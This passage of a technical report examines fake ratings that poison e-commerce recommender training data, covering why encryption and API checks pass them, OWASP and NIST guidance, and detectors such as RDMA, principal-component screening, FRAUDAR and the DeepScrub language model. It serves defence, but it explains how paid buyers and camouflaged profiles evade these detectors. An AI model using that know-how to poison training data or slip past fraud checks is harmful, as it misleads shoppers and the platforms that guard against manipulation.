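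The operator could measure the effect of the suspected fake profiles directly by training one model with them and another without them, showing each model's recommendations to a random group of shoppers, and comparing how often the charger appeared and sold. The test would include the shop's real filters, ranking stages and customers.

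## Why encryption and API checks pass fake ratings

A marketplace's website and phone app send each rating to its servers through an application programming interface (API), a set of requests that the servers accept from other software. The security controls on the API and the database behind it work well against intruders. But they don't stop the charger's seller, because the seller's fake ratings come from accounts already allowed to rate products.

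### One rating and nine controls

Suppose one of the 500 fake ratings comes from Finn, a refunded buyer. He ordered the charger from his own account, found that it hardly worked, and gave it five stars to get his $20 back. The table shows the path of his rating from his phone to the marketplace's stored data.

| Control | Question | Answer for Finn's rating | A different attack it stops or exposes |
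|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connection | Could anyone read or alter the message on its way? | No | Someone on the same network changes a one to a five |
| Login token | Does the request come from a logged-in account? | Yes, Finn's | A stranger posts in Finn's name |
| Permission check | May this account rate this product? | Yes, he bought it | A user overwrites another customer's rating |
| Format validation | Is it a whole number from one to five, for a product that exists? | Yes | Someone submits a rating of 5,000 stars |
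| Rate limit | Has this account sent too many requests? | No, only one rating | A program posts thousands of ratings from one account |
| Firewall | Does the request match a known attack or a blocked address? | No | Someone hides database commands in the review text |
| Encrypted storage | Could a thief read a stolen disk? | No | A thief copies customers' histories from a backup |
| Checksum | Has the record changed since the system saved it? | No | An intruder edits stored ratings |
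| Access log | Who did what, and when? | Finn gave five stars on Tuesday evening | An employee alters ratings and denies it |

Every control worked as its designers intended. The access log doesn't stop anything by itself, but it can help investigators afterwards, for instance to see which accounts acted together. A checksum is a short code calculated from a record, and it changes if the record does. It reveals tampering only if the intruder can't also replace the code.

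Without these controls, the seller could manipulate the charger's rating for almost nothing, with no recruiting or refunds. If the honest ratings break down as before, an intruder in the database could raise the average as much as the 500 fakes did by changing the 110 lowest ratings to five stars. With the controls in place, the seller has to submit ratings through customers' accounts and loses $9 on each one.

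Once Finn's rating is in the database, the controls protect it just as they would an honest one. If an employee suspected him and changed his five to a two by hand, the checksum would no longer match, and the log would show that the employee had tampered with the data.

### Unaltered records and true records

Together, encryption and API checks can show that a record arrived unaltered from an authorised account, but not that the record is true. David Clark and David Wilson called the missing property external consistency in a 1987 paper, reprinted in Katzke and Ruthberg's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (1989). A stored record has external consistency when it agrees with the fact in the world that it is supposed to report.

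Clark and Wilson's example was a company's purchases. Double-entry bookkeeping matches every payment with an entry in another account, so anyone who balances the books can find a mismatch. But an employee who controls the whole process can order goods from a company that doesn't exist, record a delivery and pay the bill. The books balance, although nothing reached the warehouse. A computer can't detect this directly because it normally has no sensors to inspect the shelves.

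A summary of the Clark-Wilson rules in Katzke and Ruthberg lists separate rules for authenticating users, authorising their actions, keeping logs and validating input. Another rule requires operators to verify that trusted data agree with the real world. A system can follow the first four rules even if nobody does this check.

One working group at the meeting explained how a review can miss this. Reviewers must first decide which part of the world to compare the system with. If they choose only the work of a keypunch operator, who typed paper records into a computer, they test whether the operator copied the paper correctly but not whether the paper was right. Similarly, the nine controls check only that the stored five is the five Finn sent.

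### Indirect evidence and collusion

A company can get indirect evidence that its records are true by dividing a transaction among several people. In Clark and Wilson's example, different employees authorise the order, record the arrival of the goods, record the invoice and authorise the payment, so a false purchase takes more than one dishonest person. An online order is divided in a similar way, since the buyer pays, the seller ships, a carrier delivers and the buyer rates. In a sham order, the seller or a broker secretly acts as the buyer, which removes most of the division. Finn is a separate person, but he and the seller have agreed to cheat, and Clark and Wilson warned that dividing duties does not work against collusion.

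They suggested choosing the people for each step at random, so that conspirators would need luck to end up together. A marketplace could try something similar by training only on ratings from buyers it picked at random. If it picked one buyer in ten, the seller would have to refund about 5,000 buyers to get 500 usable ratings, losing $45,000 instead of $4,500. But the marketplace would also give up nine-tenths of its honest ratings, and if its recommender learns from purchases, 5,000 orders would mislead it more than 500 would.

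The working group also thought that a result deserves more confidence when two people reach it by different methods than when they repeat the same check. By that standard, 500 more star ratings would add less confidence than a few different kinds of evidence, such as returns, complaints and repeat purchases.

Opinions are harder to verify than deliveries. Finn's rating implies that he ordered the charger, that it arrived, that he tried it, that he thinks it deserves five stars and that nobody paid him to say so. Payment and delivery records can confirm the order and the arrival. The evidence of the refund is in a PayPal account and a private Facebook group, which the marketplace normally can't see, and no database records what Finn really thinks of the charger.

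Clark and Wilson later accepted that their model works best where people can compare the data with something outside the computer. They gave weather and election forecasts as a difficult case, since nobody can check them until the event. A recommender uses a rating partly as a forecast, because it treats Finn's five stars as evidence that similar shoppers will like the charger. Later buyers' ratings and returns can test that forecast, but only after some of them have paid for a bad charger.

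### Contributing instead of breaking in

In *Securing the future of AI and machine learning at Microsoft*, Microsoft observes that attackers don't need to compromise a dataset if they are free to contribute to it. According to the article, models mostly can't tell malicious data from harmless but unusual data. Microsoft also argues that low-confidence malicious data can become trusted over time if there is enough of it and it is correctly formatted.

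Microsoft presents no measurements for this last point, but the charger shows how it could happen. A shop might give a product's average less weight while it has only a few ratings, and full weight once it has several hundred. The 500 fakes would take the charger past such a threshold, so a rule meant to guard against averages based on too few ratings would make the false average count for more.

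In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) called data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, because there were no standard ways to detect or counter it and developers depended on training data from untrusted sources. They also noted that security engineers and data scientists typically have different skills. A security engineer who looks at Finn's rating sees a valid request and a data scientist sees a valid row in a table, so neither has an obvious reason to ask whether Finn meant it.

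### API security that covers abuse

Good API security goes beyond the nine controls. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, keeps a list of the ten most important API risks. Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks* reports that the 2023 edition added "Unrestricted Access to Sensitive Business Flows", a category for harm that people cause through functions that work as intended.

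A10 Networks' *Unrestricted Access to Sensitive Business Flows* lists buying a product and posting a comment as examples of sensitive flows. The same behaviour may be acceptable in one industry and a serious risk in another. A marketplace that trains its recommender on orders and ratings has good reason to treat both as sensitive, even if each request is harmless by itself.

The usual countermeasures target automation. *API 06:2023 — Unrestricted Access to Sensitive Business Flows* recommends strong rate limits and restrictions on suspicious devices and risky internet addresses. It also recommends checking for transactions too fast for a person and adding a captcha or a similar test. These measures would catch a crude version of the charger campaign, in which one program ran all 500 accounts from one computer and posted every rating within a minute. They also make cheating more expensive,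 because a seller who can't use bots has to pay people.

Finn's rating has none of these signs. He uses his own phone, takes as long as any other customer and can solve a captcha. Campaigns in He and colleagues' study typically lasted six days. Over that time, 500 ratings would come to about 83 a day, each from a different account. A limit on ratings per account could reduce that number only if it stopped customers from rating anything.

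The marketplace could count ratings per product instead. If the charger's 200 honest ratings took a year to arrive, 83 in one day would stand out. But a discount or a mention on television can cause a similar surge, and if the 500 buyers posted over several months, there might be no surge. The marketplace would be estimating which customers are honest rather than checking whether requests are valid, and it will sometimes be wrong. Purchase checks and fake-profile detectors have the same problem.

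### What current guidance asks for

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's classification of attacks on machine learning. Its definition of data poisoning covers the charger campaign, even though nobody broke into anything. According to National Law Review's *NIST Finalizes Cyber Attack Guidance for Adversarial Machine Learning*, the document defines terms, identifies unsolved problems and describes ways to limit the damage from attacks. It is meant for people who design, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems. An auditor can use it to establish that fake ratings belong in a security review, but it does not give shops a list of tests to pass.

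OWASP's AI Exchange, a free guide written by more than 70 specialists, describes a very similar attack in *Development-time threats*, its chapter on data and training. In this example of data poisoning, someone creates fake accounts and enters positive reviews so that products are recommended more often. The same list of examples includes hacking the training database and altering data in transit.

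The August 2025 edition of the guide separates conventional IT controls from those that data scientists apply. To prevent poisoning, OWASP recommends keeping training data in restricted areas, hiding it from engineers who don't need to see it, and checking suppliers. These measures protect data from people who shouldn't have access, so they have no effect on Finn. Stored hashes, a kind of checksum, don't catch him either, because his rating never changes after he submits it.

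The data scientists' controls are more relevant. OWASP states that standard data quality checks are not enough for AI because somebody may have altered the data on purpose, though checking format and range helps a little. It advises operators to also look for statistical anomalies, filtering out records that deviate strongly and investigating those that deviate moderately. It acknowledges that this can remove rare but genuine data and miss fakes that resemble normal data. OWASP also criticises the ISO/IEC 5259 series, the international standards on data quality for machine learning, for not mentioning ways to detect malicious changes. A marketplace could therefore follow those standards without looking for fake ratings.

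OWASP's distinction between two kinds of poisoning fits recommenders badly. Targeted attacks affect a model's response only to specific inputs, while sabotage affects its response to regular inputs and is, according to OWASP, relatively easy to detect. A promotion attack works on ordinary shoppers with ordinary histories, so by this definition it is closer to sabotage, but it may change the results for only one product. Lam and Riedl's attacks barely showed up in routine accuracy tests, so an operator who expected such tests to reveal poisoning could easily miss the charger.

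### An audit of three AI frameworks

Many organisations also rely on general AI governance frameworks for security. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) examined how well three of these frameworks protect organisations that use them as security guidance: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from Britain's data protection regulator (the ICO), and the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). The British and European documents were designed to protect people's rights or promote trustworthy AI, and the study doesn't criticise them for that.

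Five researchers read the frameworks line by line. They looked for any recommendation that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written, then rated how likely and how severe the harm would be. They worked independently at first and agreed closely, scoring between 0.84 and 0.90, where 1 means perfect agreement.

Researchers found 136 concerns: 78 in the NIST framework, 30 in the ICO toolkit and 28 in ALTAI. About two-thirds came from missing procedures or vague wording. The NIST framework, for example, uses the term "acceptable limits" without defining it. The ICO toolkit suggests that organisations map how data moves through their systems but doesn't require it. A shop without such a map might not realise that ratings collected for the product page also train its recommender.

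Four industry experts then reviewed only some of the concerns, mainly the most serious ones, to keep the survey to about an hour. The team kept a reviewed concern only if at least three of the experts supported it, and dropped twelve.

The study's percentages are less reliable than its list of concerns. Its summary gives 69.23% as the share of identified risks that the NIST framework leaves unaddressed, but a later passage gives 56.41%. The study calculates this figure by dividing the number of concerns rated high or extremely high by the number of all concerns found, so it measures how serious the listed concerns are, not what share of all risks a framework misses. One table also swaps the NIST and ALTAI totals. The study reports 69% for NIST, 75% for ALTAI and 80% for the ICO toolkit, but its formula gives about 63%, 61% and 63% when applied to the counts in the text, so the frameworks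 barely differ on this measure.

The researchers acknowledge that their risk ratings were subjective and that they may have overlooked some concerns. They also judged each framework in isolation, although companies usually combine several sets of controls. A more important limitation for fake ratings is that they counted a framework's recommendation as a concern only if it could lead to unauthorised access or expose sensitive data. Finn's rating involves neither, so a framework that raised no concerns in this audit could still have left the recommender open to manipulation by the charger's seller. The researchers call for mandatory controls against data poisoning, but they did not measure how well any framework or shop resists it.

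### Questions to add to a security review

Marshall and colleagues wrote a list of questions for security reviews of machine-learning systems, and several suit a recommender with small changes. The following suggested questions for an auditor are based on these and on Clark and Wilson's idea of external consistency.

1. Which customer actions reach the training data, and who can perform them? The answer should cover clicks, orders and returns as well as ratings.
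2. What fact does each kind of record report, and what evidence outside the record supports it? Payment and delivery can support an order. For a five-star opinion there may be no such evidence, and the operator should say so.
3. How would a dishonest seller attack these data, and what would it cost? Marshall and colleagues ask how someone could use the data to harm a competitor, and the same exercise works for promotion. It should include people who are paid to use their own accounts.
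4. What happens to data that is correctly formatted but biased? The auditor needs separate answers for the product page and for training.
5. If someone had already poisoned the data, how would the operator know? A poisoned recommender produces no error message. The operator needs figures for individual products, such as a sudden rise in the number of shoppers who see one.
6. How many honest customers do the checks wrongly flag, and what happens to their ratings?
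7. Can the operator trace a bad rating to every model that learned from it, and retrain those models without it?
8. Who is responsible for false ratings that pass every technical check? The security, fraud and data science teams may each assume that another team is dealing with them.

To answer these questions, an auditor could ask the operator to add 500 simulated fake profiles to a copy of the training data, run the usual checks and retrain the recommender. The operator would then report how many fakes the checks removed and how much the rest raised the charger's hit ratio. Some of the simulated profiles should have long, mostly honest histories like Finn's, because a test with only crude fakes would make the checks look better than they are. A penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break into a system, would not answer these questions, because the charger's seller never breaks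 in.

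## Screening ratings before training

A marketplace can accept a valid rating from a valid account and still exclude it from training. Wang and colleagues divide defences against poisoning into filters, which remove suspect data before training, and training methods that withstand any that the filters miss. A filter has to judge from incomplete evidence whether a rating is honest. When a rating arrives, the marketplace can check the account's history and the order behind the rating. Later, it can compare the account's whole profile with a million others.

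### Checks when a rating arrives

Purchase verification checks whether the account bought the product. Payment and delivery records are real evidence because they come from outside the rating. Requiring them stops the cheapest kind of fraud, in which one person registers hundreds of empty accounts and gives five stars from each. Every fake rating now needs an order, so the charger's seller loses $9 on each refunded buyer, whereas an unverified rating might have cost almost nothing.

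Refunded buyers pass a check that requires an order for each rating, because they did buy the product. Sham orders can pass too. *Traceable LLM Reasoning for Fake-Order Fraud Detection* (You, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies such orders on a platform where customers order local services online and use them in person. If a recommender learns from orders, requiring an order adds no protection, because the sham order is itself the false data.

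Accepting ratings only from verified buyers also excludes some honest people, such as those who got the product as a gift or bought it in another shop. New sellers are hurt most. If one buyer in twenty leaves a rating (an invented figure), a new product needs 400 sales to collect 20 ratings, while an established rival already has thousands.

A shop can also make each account expensive, for instance by ignoring ratings from accounts that have spent less than $50. Posting ratings is easy to automate, so a cost per account deters bulk operators better than a cost per rating. The operator of 500 empty accounts would have to place orders worth $25,000 before all of them counted, although the operator could resell some of the goods. Refunded buyers with long shopping histories already meet the requirement, so the rule gives sellers more reason to use them, and their ratings are the hardest to tell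 from honest ones. The shop would also lose a lot of data. If a fifth of the million accounts had spent less than $50, it would ignore nearly 200,000 honest customers, most of them new or poor, to hinder one seller with 500 accounts.

Holding new ratings back for a while lets the shop check them against returns, complaints and the accounts' other activity. The delay is most useful for new products. *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks* (2026) warns that organised groups can quickly dominate a product's first reviews, which misleads both shoppers and the detection algorithms that run later. The algorithms presumably fail because they treat the early reviews as normal.

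The hold would have to be long. If the marketplace deleted fakes at the rate and speed that He and colleagues observed on Amazon, a 53-day hold would keep a little over 100 of the charger's 500 fake ratings out of training. Nearly 400 would still enter it after the hold, so a seller willing to wait would lose only time. An honest new seller's first good ratings would take almost two months to affect recommendations, and so would the first buyers' warnings about a bad charger. A shop can reduce that harm by publishing ratings immediately and delaying only their use in training, but the fakes would then appear on the product page.

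### How far a profile strays from the average

Detection in stored data began with the observation that somebody who praises a bad product disagrees with most of its other buyers. Rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA) measures how much a user disagrees with everyone else:

RDMA(u) = (1 / N(u)) × Σ |r(u, i) − m(i)| / n(i)

The sum runs over the N(u) products that user u has rated, m(i) is the average rating of product i, and n(i) is its number of ratings. Dividing by n(i) gives more weight to disagreements on products with few ratings, where a few fake ratings can do the most damage.

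The table shows the calculation for the six profiles in Ana's example. Each cell gives one product's contribution, and the last column gives the profile's average contribution. With the fakes included, products A, B and C have six ratings each and averages of 4.83, 4.00 and 1.67. The charger has five ratings and an average of 3.00.

| Profile | A | B | C | Charger | RDMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
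| Ana | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.11 | not rated | 0.05 |
| Ben | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Cal | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Dee | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Each fake | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

The fakes score below honest Ben and Dee, so any threshold that caught the fakes would also catch Ben and Dee. The fakes score low partly because they rate A, B and C very close to the average, while honest people have individual tastes. They also moved the average that the formula uses, raising the charger's from 1.67 to 3.00, so Dee's honest one-star rating is now as far from the average as a fake five-star rating.

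The statistic works much better with averages and counts from before the fakes arrived. Each fake then scores 0.32, about twice Dee's score, which stays at 0.16. The correction matters even more in the full-sized marketplace, where the 500 fakes have raised the charger's average to 4.14. A fake five is 0.86 stars from that average and an honest two is 2.14 away, so a detector that used the current average would flag the honest buyers. Using an older average solves this problem only for products that have a rating history, which new products lack.

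Researchers rarely use RDMA alone. *Detecting Abnormal Profiles in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2015) combines twelve measures of rating behaviour. One is RDMA without the division by N(u), which gives long profiles higher scores, and another measures how much a user's ratings vary. Huang and colleagues also compared the ratings a profile gives its likely targets with its other ratings, and trained classifiers on several such statistics together.

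A classifier can learn to detect fake profiles from labelled examples of fake and honest ones. In early experiments, classifiers caught nearly all the fakes in an average attack, but researchers had generated the training and test fakes from the same recipe. Computed attacks follow no fixed recipe, and IndirectAD's fakes usually evaded a published detector. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed more than 40 countermeasures and identified which attacks each one should stop or miss. This is more useful for choosing a detector than a single accuracy figure.

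### Mehta's principal-component method

In *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering*, Mehta (2007) wrote that detectors at the time had low precision and needed a lot of training data. To avoid needing any labelled examples, he used principal component analysis, a standard technique for summarising many measurements with a few combined ones, and treated each user as a measurement.

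1. The program rescales every user's ratings to the same average and spread, and fills the empty cells with zeros.
2. It calculates the covariance of every pair of users, which is large when two people like and dislike the same products.
3. It finds the principal components, the few weighted combinations of users that account for most of the variation in the table.
4. It adds up each user's squared weights in the first three to five components, and flags the users with the lowest totals.

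Real people share tastes, so most of them contribute to the main components. In the random and average designs, a program picks products at random for each fake profile and rates them near the average. The fake profiles resemble each other but follow none of the large patterns of taste, so their weights on the main components are small.

Mehta reported high accuracy, and Mehta and Nejdl (2009) developed the approach further in *Unsupervised strategies for shilling detection and robust collaborative filtering*. The method ranks users by suspicion but doesn't determine how many to flag. In the published tests, the researchers set the cut-off to the true number of fakes, which no operator knows. If the charger's marketplace had 500 fake accounts but flagged 5,000, at least 4,500 of the flagged accounts would be honest, even if the ranking were perfect.

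Attack designers soon found a way around it too. Random selection of the extra products had given their earlier fakes away, so they began choosing those products from a list of popular items, as real shoppers tend to do. Finn, the refunded buyer, has no random selection in his profile either, because he chose everything else in it for himself.

### Dense groups and FRAUDAR

A seller can make each fake profile look ordinary, but a broker who serves many sellers sends the same accounts to the same products again and again. That leaves a pattern in the graph of ratings, where each account and each product is a point and each rating is a link between them. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, searched for groups with unusually many links. In its simplest form, their density score for a group S is

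g(S) = ratings inside S / (accounts in S + products in S)

The algorithm starts with the whole graph and repeatedly removes the point with the fewest remaining links. It then returns the highest-scoring group it found. Suppose three accounts have all rated the same three products, and one honest customer has rated one of them. Those seven points share ten ratings, a score of 1.43. Without the honest customer, six points share nine ratings, a score of 1.5. Removing another point would lower the score to 1.2, so the algorithm returns the three accounts and their three products.

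This shortcut can miss the densest group, but the group it finds scores at least half as high. If the densest group's score is g*, each of its members must have at least g* links to the others, because otherwise removing that member would raise the score. The algorithm always removes the point with the fewest links, so just before it removes the first member of this group, every point still in the graph has at least g* links. Each link joins two points, so the graph's score at that moment is at least half of g*.

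The design also deals with camouflage, the honest-looking ratings that fake accounts add to hide. Those ratings go to products outside the group, so they don't enter its score and can't lower it. The same holds for accounts hijacked from real users. A refined version gives less weight to ratings of very popular products, which many honest people also rate.

Hooi and colleagues tested FRAUDAR on real fraud, but on Twitter rather than in a shop. In a 2009 snapshot with 1.47 billion follower links, the algorithm found a block of 4,031 by 4,313 accounts in which 68% of all possible links existed. Twitter had missed these accounts for seven years, although most of them had posted tweets showing that they used services that sell followers, compared with almost none in two control groups.

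In the charger's campaign, 500 accounts each gave a fake rating to the same single product, so the group scores 500 / 501, or about 1. If 25 accounts had each rated the same 20 products instead, the number of ratings would be the same but the score would be 500 / 45, or about 11. *On Finding Dense Subgraphs in Bipartite Graphs* (2018) confirmed by experiment that FRAUDAR handles lopsided groups like the charger's badly, although FRAUDAR resisted camouflage that defeated CatchSync, an older detector. FRAUDAR therefore works well against a broker who reuses accounts for many clients, but poorly against 500 people who each accepted a refund for one charger and otherwise shop for themselves.

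Later work has mostly focused on graphs that are very large or keep changing. *Dupin* (2025) handles massive graphs by searching for dense groups in parallel. *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks* addresses shops where products appear and disappear every day, which keeps changing the graph that a detector has learned from.

### Learning from trusted customers

Shops have few confirmed examples of fakes to learn from, because most attacks go undetected. *On Detecting Data Pollution Attacks On Recommender Systems Using Sequential GANs* (Shahrasbi, Mani and colleagues, 2020), a paper from WalmartLabs, suggests starting with customers the retailer already trusts, such as logged-in people who use the site a lot. Two neural networks train together on these customers' sessions. One learns to generate realistic sessions, and the other learns to tell them from the real ones. The second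 network then checks everyone else's sessions and flags those that don't look genuine.

The team used 3.4 million grocery orders from Instacart and 1.85 million browsing sessions from an unnamed shop, but simulated the attacks. They randomly split the Instacart data into trusted and untrusted halves before any attack, which guaranteed that the trusted half was clean. A real shop has no such guarantee. If it marked busy customers as trusted, it would probably include Finn because of his long history, and the networks would learn to treat sessions like his as genuine.

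### DeepScrub

DeepScrub, which You and colleagues at ByteDance presented in July 2026, is a language model trained on fraud that a platform had punished. It uses the evidence about an order to classify it as a normal purchase, a merchant's attempt to inflate a product's sales, or an influencer's attempt to reach a higher level on the platform by buying from themselves or hiring others to buy.

The data consist of about 150,000 orders from one year. The fraudulent orders came from the platform's enforcement records, which included orders that experts had labelled, reliable rules had caught, or law enforcement had confirmed. For the normal class, the team chose orders that were unlikely to be fraudulent, such as orders for expensive goods, purchases with long consultations beforehand or reviews afterwards, and orders from long-standing customers with extensive purchase histories. They then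 removed ambiguous cases. These choices make the labels more reliable and the task easier, but the model has also learned to associate a long history and a review with honesty, although refunded buyers often have both.

A program first turns each order's evidence into text. For example, it describes a network of connected accounts as a group of 17 linked accounts, and it briefly summarizes repeated actions. The model, which has eight billion parameters, was initially trained on a large collection of fraud-control documents, mixed with fifteen times as much general text to preserve its general abilities. It was then trained on worked explanations of past cases, and after that with reinforcement learning. The reward depends on whether the verdict is right, the model's stated confidence, and whether its reasoning makes the right verdict more likely. When a first answer scores badly, two other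 models identify what it missed, and the model generates a new answer.

The confidence reward is flawed because it never penalizes high confidence. A correct answer earns full marks for high confidence, two-thirds for medium and one-third for low, but a wrong answer earns nothing at any confidence level. An operator therefore shouldn't read the model's reported confidence as a probability.

You et al. trained their model on the earlier 80% of the orders and tested it on the later 20%, with equal numbers from each class. For each class in the table, precision is the share of the model's labels that were right, recall is the share of the class that the model found, and F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

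| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influencer inflating their level | 91.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% |
| Merchant inflating sales | 80.0% | 75.1% | 77.4% |
| Normal order | 83.2% | 86.9% | 85.0% |
| Average | 84.9% | 86.0% | 85.3% |

The hardest class was merchants inflating sales, which is the closest to the charger campaign. Most of the improvement over an ordinary language model came from training on the platform's own labelled cases. A model four times as large without this training averaged an F1 of 76.5%. A similar eight-billion-parameter model with ordinary training on the labelled cases scored 82.6%, and DeepScrub's more elaborate methods added 2.7 points.

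A four-week pilot tested DeepScrub in the platform's daily work. Simple rules first picked out about 10,000 suspicious orders. DeepScrub and the regular first-stage reviewers each assessed all of them, and senior fraud experts made the final decision on each order.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScrub | 91.8% | 88.5% |
| First-stage human reviewers | 75.2% | 49.7% |

The human reviewers missed half of the fraud in the orders they checked. DeepScrub is now in regular use and has cut first-stage manual review by 94% and the time per order from over ten minutes to a few seconds. These are the best results on real shopping fraud among the detectors described here, but the recall figure covers only orders that the rules had already flagged. Fake orders that triggered no rule never reached DeepScrub or the human reviewers. The platform also has evidence that a shop selling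 chargers lacks, such as a burst of orders that nobody ever redeems. Finn's order would not show this sign, because his charger was delivered to his house.

### Why reviewers need reasons

A fraud verdict can lead to a penalty, which the merchant can appeal. You et al. describe an honest business with several branches, whose frequent orders, returning customers and odd geographic patterns look like signs of fake orders. In such a case, a score of 0.93 gives a reviewer no evidence to check. If a written explanation mentions linked accounts and unredeemed orders, the reviewer can look up both and the merchant has something specific to answer.

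The explanation is better treated as a list of evidence than as an account of how the model reached its verdict. Many of the explanations it learned from came from another language model, which was given the correct label and wrote reasoning that led to it. People then removed explanations that did not fit the label. A model trained this way could argue persuasively for a wrong verdict. Reviewers are protected only if they check the cited facts against the records, which takes longer than reading the explanation.

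### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a marketplace has one million accounts, 500 of them fake, and runs a detector that finds 95% of fake profiles and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones (its false positive rate). The detector would flag 475 fake profiles and 9,995 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
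| Fake | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Honest | 9,995 | 989,505 | 999,500 |
| Total | 10,470 | 989,530 | 1,000,000 |

Only 475 of the 10,470 flags, or 4.5%, are correct. The share is this low because only one account in 2,000 is fake, even though a flagged account is about 90 times as likely to be fake as a random one. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.05%, or one honest account in 2,100.

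Published tests that use equal numbers of fake and honest cases don't show how often a model's flags would be wrong when fakes are rare. DeepScrub labelled 13.1% of the normal orders in its test as some kind of fraud, and its figures imply that it recognised about 91% of the fraudulent orders as fraud. If 1% of a shop's orders were fake and the model judged every order with the same error rates, it would flag about 1,300 honest orders for every 91 fake ones, and only 7% of its flags would be right. ByteDance instead screens orders with rules first, so fraud makes up a larger share of the orders the model judges.

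The charger's marketplace could do the same by first picking out suspicious products, then checking the accounts that rated them. Among the 700 accounts that rated the charger, the same detector would flag 475 fakes and two honest buyers, so 99.6% of its flags would be correct.

The shop must then find the manipulated products, which is hard for the same reason, since most products are not manipulated. But two checks in a row wrongly flag fewer honest ratings than one. If the first check wrongly selects one in a hundred unmanipulated products, and the second wrongly flags one in a hundred of those products' honest raters, only about one honest rating in 10,000 is flagged. This assumes that the two errors are unrelated, which may not be true. When a television programme mentions a product, many new customers may arrive at once and rate nothing else, which could trigger both checks.

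### Deleting, down-weighting or reviewing

The operator still has to decide what to do with the flagged accounts. The next table shows the charger's average rating after each of five responses to the 10,470 flags. The average is only a rough guide to what the recommender would do, but it makes the responses comparable. The last two rows use the recall figures from the ByteDance pilot and assume that reviewers clear every honest buyer of the charger.

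| Response | Fake ratings that still count | Charger's average |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the flags | 500 | 4.14 |
| Delete all flagged ratings | 25 | 2.34 |
| Count flagged ratings at one-tenth | 25 in full, 475 at one-tenth | 2.80 |
| Human review, then delete | 264 | 3.71 |
| Review by a model like DeepScrub, then delete | 80 | 2.86 |

Deletion works best for the charger, but it removes the ratings of 9,995 honest people. They would make up only 1% of honest users, but probably not a random sample. RDMA gives high scores to people who rate obscure products and often disagree with the majority, such as collectors of old radios. The recommender could become noticeably worse for collectors even if its overall accuracy hardly changed. In one early experiment, a filter that removed suspicious neighbours raised the prediction error by about 10% on data that nobody had attacked.

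Deleting the flagged reviews from the product page as well could be risky under the American rule, because only one flag in 22 is correct, and that is a poor basis for a reasonable belief that a review is fake. The shop would be safer if it had applied the same test to positive and negative reviews.

Down-weighting still uses some information from every rater and is easy to reverse. A shop might count each flagged rating in proportion to the chance that its author is honest, but it needs to calculate that chance for the product in question. Across the whole site, a flagged account has a 95.5% chance of being honest, so using that figure would leave the flagged fakes with nearly all of their influence and lower the charger's average only from 4.14 to 4.12. Among the charger's own raters, the chance is 0.4%, and the same rule would almost remove the fakes.

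Human review would spare most honest users but takes far more work. At ten minutes per account, the 10,470 flags would take 1,745 hours, about a year's work for one person. People who review mostly honest accounts all day may also do worse than the pilot's reviewers, who knew that a rule had found something suspicious in every order. If the shop first narrows the search to the charger's raters, one person can check the remaining 477 flags in two weeks. In the meantime, the shop can leave those ratings out of training. This does very little harm to two honest buyers, and the shop can restore their ratings if the reviewer clears them.

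## Training methods that limit the effect of fake ratings

Screening always misses some fake ratings, so other defences limit the damage from those ratings by changing how the recommender learns. Some of these defences are supported by mathematical proofs and others by experiments. A proof can hold even against a seller who knows exactly how the defence works, but the published proofs guarantee little about any single product.

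### A bound on average distortion

Yan and Van Roy proved a limit on manipulation for a class of recommenders that they call linear:

distortion ≤ (1/n) ln(1/(1 − r))

Here n is the number of products a user has already rated, and r is the share of the training data from manipulators. Distortion is how far the manipulated data shift the system's predicted probabilities, averaged over those n products.

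A linear recommender trained on both honest and fake ratings predicts with a weighted average of two sets of probabilities, one it would have learned from the honest ratings alone and one it would have learned from the fake ratings alone. Each new rating from a user is evidence about which set describes that user better. The set learned from fake ratings usually describes users badly, so its weight falls as a user rates more products.

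In Yan and Van Roy's example, a system's predictions of whether people will like a product are right 80% of the time before manipulators supply 10% of all ratings. For a user with 21 ratings, the bound is (1/21) × ln(1/0.9) = 0.0050. The largest possible loss of accuracy is the square root of half this, which is 0.05, or five percentage points, so the system is still right at least 75% of the time. Even if manipulators supplied half the data, accuracy for a user with 100 ratings would fall by at most six points. For a user with one rating, it could fall by 23 points at the 10% level. Yan and Van Roy therefore suggest that a shop could ask new users to rate a set number of products before it recommends anything, although many shoppers would never rate as many as 21.

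The proof covers every manipulation strategy, even when manipulators coordinate and have seen all the honest ratings. It doesn't extend to nearest-neighbour methods, in which fake profiles that cause bad predictions can remain among a user's neighbours while honest profiles drop out. In tests on Netflix ratings, a nearest-neighbour algorithm far exceeded the bound, while a linear algorithm and a closely related one stayed under it.

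The bound is an average over products, and Yan and Van Roy warn that it does not guarantee that manipulators will have little influence on any particular one. A promotion attack can exploit this because it needs to change only one product. If the charger's seller supplies 0.05% of the data, a shopper with 21 ratings loses at most 0.35 points of accuracy on average, but the whole distortion could fall on the charger and reach 1.6 points there. The bound also averages over shoppers. If the distortion fell entirely on 1% of them, or 10,000 people in the marketplace, their predictions for the charger could shift by up to 16 points. The bound does not directly cover top-20 lists either. Yan and Van Roy considered measuring the quality of the top recommendations but found that too difficult to analyse.

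### Influence that accounts have to earn

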